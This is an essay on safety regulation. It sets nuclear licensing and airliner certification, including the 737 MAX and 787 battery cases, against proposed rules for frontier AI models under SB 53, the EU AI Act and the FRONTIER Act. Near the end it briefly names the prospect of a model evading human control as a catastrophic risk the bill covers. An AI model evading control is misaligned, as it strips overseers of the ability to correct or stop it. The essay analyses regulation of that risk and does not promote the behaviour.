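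In the 1960s the regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10 percent of those accidents to the design of the airplane's systems. For Concorde, they therefore wanted all such accidents together to occur less than once in 10 million hours:

0.1 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000,000

An applicant would have had to identify every catastrophic condition and add up the probabilities, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. When they wrote the same approach into the general British requirements, they assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic conditions caused by its systems, and they gave each an equal share:

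1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. Applicants can now examine each condition separately, which saves a lot of work, but the method doesn't include a check on their total probability. If an airplane had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total would be three times what the British regulators had intended.

Suppose 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. The expected number of occurrences of one condition at the limit would be 0.09, which means roughly a 9 percent chance that it happens at all. If the airplane had 100 such conditions, the expected number of accidents would be nine.

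The FAA says the numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It has kept them because airplanes designed with them, together with the ban on catastrophic single failures and the rest of its guidance, have had an acceptable record in service. It also warns that a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates the failure can occur. No test program could measure such a low rate directly, and a regulator could not transfer the figure to another technology without a similar record for that technology.

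### Two channels and one power supply

In this invented example, an airliner has a flight-control function whose complete loss would be catastrophic, so the manufacturer provides two identical channels, either of which can perform it alone. Each channel fails on average once in 100,000 hours. An average flight lasts five hours, and both channels are working at takeoff.

The chance that a particular channel fails during the flight is 5 × 1/100,000, or 5 in 100,000. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail is the square of this, or 2.5 in a billion per flight. Dividing by five hours gives 0.5 in a billion per flight hour, which is half the limit.

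Suppose a reviewer notices that both channels draw electricity from the same supply. If the supply fails once in a million hours, the function is lost just as often, which is 1,000 times the limit, and having a second channel makes almost no difference.

The manufacturer might reply that its supply fails only once in 10 billion hours. Adding that rate to the earlier figure gives 0.6 in a billion, so the design still meets the numerical limit. It nevertheless fails section 25.1309 because a single failure would cause a catastrophe.

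This is a common-cause failure. The FAA's definition of a single failure covers it by including any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. The burden of proof is therefore on the applicant, whereas the nuclear criteria leave the question open.

Separate power supplies would fix the immediate problem, but the engineers would then have to look for other connections between the channels. The FAA's list of possible common causes includes loss of power, localized fire, leaking fluids, faulty maintenance and a sensor that supplies several systems. Analysts study each zone of the airplane to see what lies close together, then consider outside events, such as a burst tire or a bird strike, that could damage several things at once. They also look for mistakes in the requirements or design that both channels share, such as programming errors in software that both run.

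### Failures that nobody notices

In the example, both channels were known to be working at takeoff. But a standby channel might fail without warning and go unnoticed for months, which engineers call a latent failure. According to the FAA, the rules before 2024 did not prevent it from certifying an airplane in which a latent failure plus one more failure could cause a catastrophe.

The amendment requires applicants to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and to minimize how long those that remain stay hidden. If a catastrophe could result from just two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, the applicant must also show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. In these cases, the chance of catastrophe once the hidden failure is present must be remote, and the probability of the hidden failure may not exceed 1 in 1,000.

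Suppose the invented airplane now has a main channel and a standby that can fail unnoticed, each failing once in 100,000 hours. If mechanics test the standby every 100 hours, the chance that it has failed by the time of the next test is 1 in 1,000. That satisfies the limit on hidden failures. But multiplying that chance by the main channel's failure rate gives 10 in a billion per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Testing every 10 hours would reduce the result to one in a billion. The required test becomes part of the airplane's approved maintenance instructions, so the airline has to keep doing it.

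The argument over this rule illustrates how a code develops. The FAA first proposed a 1-in-1,000 limit for all significant latent failures that were impractical to eliminate. The avionics company Garmin objected that this would be a burden for failures that could do harm only in combination with several others. The FAA kept the limit as a requirement for the two-failure cases, but moved the general limit into its circular as one acceptable approach. It also chose "fault tolerance" over the European rule's "redundancy", because it intended section 25.1309 to be performance-based and thought "redundancy" might be read as requiring a particular kind of design.

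The amendment also drew on recommendations that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, made after past accidents. They concerned jammed rudders, worn parts and unsupported assumptions in safety assessments of new technology. One of them, made in 1999, took 25 years to reach the regulations.

### Software without a failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out. Software does not wear out, but if it contains an error, it will do the wrong thing whenever the conditions that trigger the error arise. Nobody can calculate how often that will happen without knowing what the error is, and an engineer who knew that would correct the error.

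The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because engineers cannot identify every state a system can be in or run enough tests to cover them all. Applicants may instead use "development assurance", a set of planned activities meant to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation. These activities must be more rigorous when a failure would have worse consequences.

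For software, the usual means of compliance is DO-178C, the successor to the industry guideline DO-178B. It assigns software a level from A to E based on the most severe failure condition the software could contribute to.

| Software level | Worst failure condition | Number of objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

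The objectives include plans, reviews, tests and tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. At Level A, someone other than the person who did the work must verify the results for many of these objectives.

Testing requirements become stricter from Level C to Level A. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning sounds if the airplane is below 1,000 feet and the landing gear is up. At Level B, two tests could cover this decision, one in which the warning sounds and one in which it doesn't. Level A requires a third, so that the warning can be silenced once by changing only the altitude and once by changing only the landing gear.

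The applicant calculates the probability of hardware failures, and treats the work done under DO-178C as sufficient protection against software errors at the relevant level of severity. DO-178C assigns no failure probability to any level, so completing all 71 objectives does not entitle the applicant to claim that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours.

Aviation therefore already accepts evidence about process where it cannot measure reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the methods as quite elementary, mainly code reviews, static analysis (automated checks that don't run the program) and testing. These methods are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to carry them out, and their record is very good. This is somewhat encouraging for AI regulation, but DO-178C depends on comparing the software with detailed written requirements at every stage, and frontier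 models lack such requirements.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward, which changed how the airplane handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The airplane had two sensors measuring its nose's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

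Boeing classified unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition because it assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabilizer moving and stop it with an existing procedure. A major condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. Under Boeing's classification, therefore, relying on one sensor did not break the rule.

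In both accidents the sensor gave false readings soon after takeoff, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crews also faced a stall warning and conflicting information about airspeed and altitude. The Lion Air captain countered the movement more than 20 times before the airplane went out of control.

The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabilizer movement in a simulator but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it, so the pilots did not face the other warnings a bad sensor would set off. A month later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation experts, found that the certification documents Boeing gave the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to low-speed flight and increased how far it could move the stabilizer at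 one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. The committee also reported that in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic.

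The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not operate if they disagree by more than a set amount. It activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA also required new pilot training.

The problem seems to have been how Boeing and the FAA applied the code, which already contained the necessary safeguard. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the FAA's long-standing policy on single failures would have ruled out the single-sensor design. Boeing also had evidence from its own simulator that the classification might be wrong. The crashes fit Bloomfield and Rushby's point about faulty requirements, since MCAS did what its designers had specified.

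The House committee argued instead that a system in which a compliant airplane could crash twice in five months was fundamentally flawed. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the airplane had complied with the regulations. The code did have a weak point, because it allowed the severity of a failure to be rated on an assumption about pilots without requiring a realistic test of that assumption.

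A special committee appointed by the Department of Transportation defended the certification process in January 2020. It concluded that certifying the MAX as a new type, instead of as a change to the existing 737, would not have made it safer. That seems plausible, because a new application would have involved the same judgment about how pilots would react.

Misapplication of the code seems to better explain why this airplane was certified, but the code made the mistake easier. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA says its 2024 circular follows that law's instruction to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. Under the circular, applicants should also verify that the crew will recognize a warning, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

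The FAA still does not think anyone can assign a useful probability to pilot error. If a warning is recognizable and the response does not overload the crew, an applicant may assume that the crew will respond successfully. Whether those conditions hold is a matter of judgment, supported by simulator or flight tests where necessary.

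## What regulators do when no design code fits

The General Design Criteria and Part 25 were both written for familiar kinds of machines. When an applicant has proposed something else, US regulators have reviewed the design on its own merits, added rules for its unusual features, assembled rules for a new class of aircraft, or written a new framework around the results a plant must achieve. A regulator of frontier AI models could choose among the same options, though each relied on things the nuclear and aviation agencies already had.

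### Reviewing reactors one at a time

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors in the United States and required the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate the new industry. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the Commission judged each application separately because engineers knew too little to write universal standards and because it wanted companies to try different designs. Engineers had little experience, for example, with how long steel would last under stress in a reactor or how water would react with uranium.

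An applicant submitted a report covering the site, the construction, the plan of operation and the safety features. The Commission's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then a panel of part-time consultants, reviewed it. The commissioners could grant a construction permit if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not pose undue risk, and leave unresolved questions until the company applied for an operating license. The committee's chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment."

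Reviewers did have one common measure, the "maximum credible accident". According to an NRC account, this was the accident whose consequences no other credible accident would exceed, and analysts usually assumed it would melt much of the core. The applicant estimated how much radioactive material would leak from the containment and what dose a person at the edge of the site would receive. In 1962 the Commission put this method into its siting rules, although some people in the agency thought it was too early. The limit was 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body over two hours, with a separate limit for the thyroid.

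The method let reviewers compare very different reactors without design criteria for any of them, but the result depended on which accidents people found credible and on the containment holding.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium, designed to make more fuel than it used. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The advisory committee told the Commission privately that there was not enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. It also doubted that the company could answer its questions on schedule.

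The staff were more optimistic because the company had agreed to run tests. In August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to issue a construction permit, and added the word "conditional" to acknowledge the committee's concerns. Commissioner Harold Vance said they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but that waiting might delay a very important program. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking. When the governor of Michigan asked for the committee's report, the Commission refused.

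Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory committee a statutory body and requiring public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the committee's reports on licensing cases. Labor unions meanwhile challenged the permit in court. The Supreme Court ruled for the Commission in 1961, holding that the law allowed the Commission to leave the definitive safety finding until the operating license. Justice William Douglas warned in dissent that by then the company would have invested millions and the momentum would be on its side.

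The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The designers had added the plate late in the project as an extra safety measure. The accident injured nobody, but the reactor did not run again until 1970, and it closed for good in 1972.

The case is better evidence of how an agency behaves when it has no criteria and badly wants a project to succeed than of the advisers' foresight. The advisers had said that the evidence was insufficient, but they could hardly have predicted that a part added later would cause the blockage that led to the accident. Walker and Wellock conclude that officials found it easier to assume that safety questions would be resolved than that companies would build reactors. A written requirement might not have stopped the permit, but the commissioners would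 have had to waive it openly.

### Turning the cases into a code

The push for general criteria was largely meant to speed up licensing. A seven-member panel appointed to streamline the process recommended criteria that applicants could use at the construction-permit stage. The staff had already started working on them and issued a draft of 27 in November 1965. Reactor orders then jumped from four in 1965 to 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, according to Walker and Wellock, the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent. The average construction-permit review grew from about one year to more than 18 months.

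The Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967) describes its draft criteria as largely the principles and objectives that staff had already used to evaluate applications. None of the 22 groups and individuals who commented objected to having criteria, but some wanted only objectives and others wanted more detail. One comment was that the proposed criteria were principles and shouldn't be called criteria.

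In July 1967, the Commission published a second draft, with 70 criteria, as guidance for every type of power reactor. A later staff paper, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, proposed making them minimum requirements, but only for water-cooled plants similar to those the Commission had already approved. The staff had also dropped some specific demands after industry objected. For instance, they no longer required two independent emergency cooling systems if one system had enough redundancy. Companies also wanted to use industry codes without having to show that they were sufficient. The staff agreed that this was not always necessary, but still required applicants to evaluate the codes, because nuclear codes were not yet developed enough to be assumed sufficient.

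By then utilities were ordering plants of up to about 1,100 megawatts, while the criteria drew on experience with operating plants that produced 200 or less. In 1967 a task force reported that if emergency cooling failed in a large plant, the molten core could breach the containment. The draft criteria had required a containment designed on the assumption that emergency cooling would fail. Industry called this inconsistent, since the containment could not stay intact without that cooling, and the staff settled for a margin that accounted for degraded cooling.

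Experiments in late 1970 and early 1971 cast doubt on whether emergency cooling would work. Researchers heated a model core nine inches long, let its water escape and injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the coolant flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was far from conclusive, but nobody had expected it. The Commission still adopted the final 55 criteria in February 1971. It set lasting numerical limits on cladding temperature and oxidation only in January 1974, in a rule that followed long hearings.

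Codification therefore took about 15 years from the first applications, and regulators did not wait for the science to be settled. Most of the later applications were for one family of reactors, which gave the staff far more common practices to write down.

### Special conditions and the Airbus A380

Aviation regulators more often face a design that the code covers except for a few features. Under 14 CFR 21.16, the FAA writes a special condition when its standards are inadequate or inappropriate because of a novel or unusual feature. The condition must provide safety equivalent to that of the existing standards, and it becomes part of that airplane's certification basis.

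The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380 covered 15 subjects and listed 16 more for later documents. Some filled simple gaps. For example, Section 25.397 specifies the forces a pilot may exert on a conventional control wheel or stick, but the A380 has a small side stick that the pilot moves with one hand, so the FAA specified different loads.

The stability rules were harder to replace. In a conventional airplane, a pilot has to keep pulling on the controls to fly slower than the speed they are set for, and keep pushing to fly faster. These forces warn the pilot that the speed has changed. The A380's computers hold the flight path when the pilot lets go of the stick, so the pilot doesn't feel these forces, and the airplane could not comply with the rules as written. The FAA therefore listed the rules' purposes, which included giving pilots cues about speed and keeping the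 airplane steady during short periods of inattention. It then required the airplane to handle suitably and to make pilots adequately aware of the dangerous combination of low speed, low altitude and low thrust.

This worked because the FAA knew the purpose of the rule it was replacing. It also had precedents, since most of the A380's conditions were identical or nearly identical to those for the Airbus A340 or earlier models. Many had started as standard requirements that regulators and industry developed together. Special conditions can work rather like case law. The A380's condition on how systems affect the structure covers the same subject as section 25.302, which the FAA added to the code in 2024.

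### The Boeing 787's batteries

In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. The agency expected the 787 to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the FAA looked at problems in mobile phones and electric vehicles and identified the main dangers, including thermal runaway, in which a cell's temperature and pressure rise uncontrollably. In 2007 the FAA issued nine special conditions. One, quoted in a later NTSB letter, required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure."

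Boeing classified battery venting with smoke and fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous. It concluded from its analysis that only overcharging could start a fire, so it concentrated on preventing overcharging. It expected a short circuit inside a cell to produce smoke that the ventilation system could handle, and estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours.

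On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston. On January 16 another battery failed on a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The entire fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the estimated rate, about 0.005 venting events would be expected in that time. There had been two, almost 400 times as many. If the estimate had been correct and the failures independent, the chance of two or more events would have been roughly 1 in 70,000. That is enough to reject the estimate, though two events are too few to establish the true rate.

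Boeing's estimate came from data on about 14,000 industrial cells made by the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. That may have been enough data. Suppose, for illustration, that each cell had run for two years, or about 245 million hours altogether. If nothing fails in N hours, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/N, or about 1 in 80 million hours per cell here. A battery with eight cells would then vent less than about once in 10 million hours, as Boeing estimated. The calculation is valid only if cells in an airplane fail as rarely as cells in a factory, and GS Yuasa did not compare their use or operating environments in its analysis.

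The belief that a short circuit would affect only one cell had even less support. In November 2006 GS Yuasa had driven a nail into one cell of a preproduction battery, and the neighboring cells got hotter but did not vent. JTSB (2014), the report of Japan's accident investigators, concluded that thermal runaway did not develop, very likely because the battery box was not grounded as it would be on the airplane. In Boston the failure spread from one cell to the other seven. There had also been two incidents during development that the FAA knew about, a battery fire in November 2006 and a venting event in 2009. Investigators suspected internal short circuits in both.

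The special condition, read literally, prohibited what happened in Boston. But Boeing and FAA representatives testified that they had considered only failures that led to venting with smoke and fire, and Boeing's analysis had ruled out short circuits as a cause of fire. The NTSB found that unclear links among the special conditions, the assumptions and the proposed tests probably contributed to the FAA's failure to require a test of thermal runaway.

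The FAA grounded the US 787 fleet on January 16 and approved a new battery design in April. Boeing added insulation between the cells, enclosed the battery in stainless steel and installed a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the airplane. The enclosure and the duct protect the airplane even if the estimate of how often cells fail is wrong again.

A joint FAA–Boeing team reported in 2014 that the 787 was soundly designed, met its intended level of safety and had effective processes for correcting problems. The NTSB, however, blamed Boeing for failing to include requirements to mitigate the worst effects of a short circuit, and recommended tests that replicate the installation on the aircraft. It also wanted a panel of independent experts to advise the FAA early in the certification of new technology. The NTSB's position seems stronger because the FAA had named the right hazard six years earlier.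 Its requirement was well chosen but did little good, because the people applying it accepted a weak argument that the hazard was unimportant.

### A separate rulebook for powered-lift aircraft

When the FAA has no airworthiness standards for a class of aircraft, it selects suitable requirements under 14 CFR 21.17(b) from its codes for airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. It can also write new criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety. The FAA has used this process for airships and gliders.

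Powered-lift aircraft, which take off and land vertically but cruise on wings, are the current test of the FAA's special-class route. Joby Aviation applied in November 2018 to certify an electric aircraft with six tilting propellers that carries a pilot and four passengers. The FAA first planned to treat it as a small airplane with special conditions, and agreed on a certification basis with the company in 2020. In 2022 the agency moved powered-lift aircraft to the special-class route instead. It published Joby's final criteria in March 2024, more than five years after the application, and those for its competitor Archer Aviation two months later.

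Much of the text of the FAA's criteria for Joby's aircraft comes from the rules for small airplanes, but some concepts did not carry over. For example, those rules deal with the loss of an engine. Uneven thrust may be more dangerous for an aircraft that hovers on several propellers, so the criteria cover the change in thrust that most harms performance or handling. The FAA also put requirements for the electric engines and the propellers in the same document, although it normally certifies them separately.

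With the criteria agreed, each company still had to settle the means of compliance and then carry out the tests. The FAA also needed separate rules for training pilots and operating the aircraft, which it completed in October 2024. Neither Joby nor Archer had a type certificate by the end of 2025.

In July 2025 the FAA published general criteria for small, battery-powered aircraft of this class, so that later applicants would not have to start from scratch. Like the staff who drafted the reactor criteria, the FAA generalized from its first cases, but it did so before any of those aircraft had carried paying passengers. The criteria may need substantial revision once there is more operating experience.

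### Part 53

The NRC has done the most to replace its code. Part 53 of its regulations, in force since April 29, 2026, gives developers of any type of reactor an alternative to the older licensing rules and omits the General Design Criteria. Developers of reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt previously needed exemptions from rules written for water-cooled plants.

Under the new rules, the applicant has to show that the design will produce certain results. For design-basis accidents, *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents* in the Code of Federal Regulations sets a limit of 25 rem for a person at the site boundary during any two-hour period, the same number as in 1962. A similar limit applies farther out, at the edge of a low-population zone. For other events, the applicant has to analyze the risks to the public and show that equipment, staff and programs are reliable enough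 to deal with them. Campbell explains that the applicant proposes "comprehensive risk metrics", or measures of the plant's overall risk, and the levels it intends to meet. The NRC has to find them acceptable.

The plant also needs defense in depth. Under the definition that Lexaris reproduces, it must have at least two independent and redundant layers and must not rely exclusively on any one of them, "no matter how robust".

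The applicant then writes its own design criteria. Under *Design features for licensing-basis events* in the Code of Federal Regulations, every safety-related feature must have functional design criteria that reflect its role in meeting the dose limit. Suppose a gas-cooled reactor has fuel particles with a ceramic coating that traps radioactive material. The applicant calculates that if all the material escaped in the worst design-basis accident, a person at the boundary would receive 10,000 rem. To stay within the 25-rem limit, the plant can release no more than 0.25 percent of the material. If the applicant relies on the coating for this, the coating's functional criterion might be to retain at least 99.75 percent at the highest temperature the accident could produce. The applicant would have to support that number with tests on heated fuel and would still need another layer of protection.

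The NRC requires a water-cooled plant to have an essentially leak-tight containment. Under Part 53, a set of barriers, such as the coatings on fuel particles, can instead serve as a "functional containment" if together they limit the release of radioactive material effectively.

*Part 53* also drops the single-failure criterion. The NRC explains that the criterion ignores how much a component matters to overall risk, and that risk analysis, defense in depth and performance monitoring address the same concerns more completely. That is reasonable in principle, but unlike the single-failure test, a risk analysis needs failure rates, and many of those will be estimates for a reactor that nobody has operated.

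The NRC took a long time to write Part 53. It published an early notice about rules for all reactor types in 2006, and in 2019 Congress ordered it to write them. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes nearly six years of rulemaking, with dozens of public meetings and several advisory committee reviews. The agency still finished well before its deadline at the end of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

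Some objections come from people who wanted a flexible rule. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* complains that the risk metrics have no clear baseline. The institute expects most applicants to fall back on established benchmarks to avoid trouble with the NRC, which would make those benchmarks an implicit standard. The likely benchmarks are the NRC's health objectives, under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbors' risk of dying in other accidents or from cancer. The final rule refers to these objectives without making them binding. The institute also objects that defense in depth still limits reliance on a single feature, whatever the risk analysis finds. That limit seems worth keeping because it guards against accidents the analysis has missed.

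The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) supports using such metrics but acknowledges that they cannot provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection without other safety limits. No plant licensed under Part 53 has operated yet, so the argument over whether the rule is too loose or too vague lacks evidence from practice.

### What the regulators borrowed

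In each of these cases, the agency already had experience with related machines, a level of safety to compare the new design with, and standards for many of the parts.

| Approach | Operating experience | Comparison level of safety | Standards for parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case reactor licensing | Government test reactors | Radiation dose limits | Codes for boilers and pressure vessels |
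| Special conditions | Earlier airliners, and other industries' batteries | Existing airworthiness standards | The rest of Part 25 |
| Powered-lift criteria | Airplanes and helicopters | Existing airworthiness standards | Rules for engines and propellers |
| Part 53 | Decades of commercial reactors, and test reactors of other types | The 25-rem limit and the NRC's health objectives | Nuclear and ordinary industrial codes |

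The experience was often a poor match for the new design, as with the small reactors of the 1960s and the industrial battery cells. A regulator of AI models would have the same difficulty. Developers and users have plenty of experience with released models, but a new model may have abilities its predecessors lacked, and those abilities are likely to be the reason for requiring a license.

Standards for individual parts would help with some of the licensing review. A regulator could use existing security standards to judge how a developer protects a model's files from theft, much as the NRC relies on the ASME code for pipes and vessels. No equivalent standard exists for the trained model itself, which engineers cannot divide into components with known failure rates.

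The safety level used for comparison may be the hardest part to replace. The Atomic Energy Commission took its 25-rem figure from advice on a single emergency exposure for radiation workers, a number specialists had already debated for that other purpose. The FAA can require a side stick or a tilting propeller to be as safe as the conventional design it replaces because decades of rules and accident records describe that design. "Equivalent level of safety" has no definite meaning for a frontier model until the regulator decides what the model should be equivalent to.

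## Choosing the yardstick for a frontier model

A regulator deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough needs something to compare it with. Under the American and European laws in force in December 2026, the closest thing to a yardstick is usually a document the developer wrote. None of these laws requires an official to approve a frontier model before its release.

### The developer's own framework

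California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, but the company chooses those thresholds. Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework but cannot block a model's release.

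Reactor applicants also write criteria for their own plants, but the General Design Criteria set a minimum and the applicants need the NRC's approval for what they write. SB 53 sets no such minimum and requires no such approval.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The version that takes effect in January 2027 follows California's approach instead. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups it with the New York and California laws as closely related.

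The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, offers one way to show compliance. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework, including its own criteria for accepting risk, and reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release. It can release the model without waiting for a reply, but the Commission can find its criteria inadequate. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model, fine the company, and restrict the model or order it off the market.

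OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

### Following a framework and having an adequate one

An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that more than doubles novices' success rate on a test of dangerous biology. Novices succeed 10 percent of the time without the model and 18 percent with it, so the company releases it. The auditor confirms that the test took place, that the figures are correct and that managers applied the rule, so the company passes the audit.

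A reviewer judging adequacy would ask why the limit is a doubling. If 1,000 novices attempted the task, about 80 more would succeed with the model's help. The reviewer would also ask whether the test resembles the real task, and whether the novices tried hard enough to show what the model can do. The company could change its limit to a tripling, release a model that raises the success rate to 28 percent, and pass the next audit.

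Boeing's classification of MCAS on the 737 MAX shows how much can depend on the second kind of review. The system relied on one sensor, which was consistent with Boeing's incorrect classification.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill now before Congress, would require both kinds of review. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

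| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework; register; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report on risks from internal use |
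| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The middle tier resembles California's system with an outside audit added. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days of the change. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies would no longer have full discretion over what goes in them.

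In the top tier, the company would hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. This verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include autonomous cyberattacks, a model evading human control, and weapons assistance that is not publicly available.

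Like the clifftop goal that Penny and colleagues described, this definition sets a goal without a way to measure whether it has been met. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. A verifier who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 calculates an expected loss of $100 million and passes the model. Another, who puts the chance at 1 in 10, calculates a loss of $10 billion and fails the model. The definition doesn't help them choose between the two estimates. It also doesn't require that the people who bear the risk receive the benefits.

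The verifiers would supply most of the detail. To get a license, each would submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, but beyond those, two verifiers might test similar models differently.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees this variety as an advantage. It expects the bill to attract former AI company engineers and insurance specialists. It traces the idea to the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023. In these markets, the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete on how to achieve them.

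Because developers choose their verifiers, verifiers could also compete by being lenient. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules. It would also revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified fell short of the acceptable level, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But a licensed verifier could be sued over a catastrophe only for willful misconduct, so it would have less to lose than an ordinary professional adviser.

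This bill does not require anyone to approve a model before release. It licenses the verifier, and an unfavorable report does not by itself stop the developer. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill defers to later regulations on when corrective action becomes compulsory.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If the evidence were inconclusive,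 the developer could keep its model on the market, whereas a reactor applicant in that position doesn't get a license.

The July text would also stop states from making new rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban would include requirements to get approval before releasing a model, so a state could not fill the gap with its own license.

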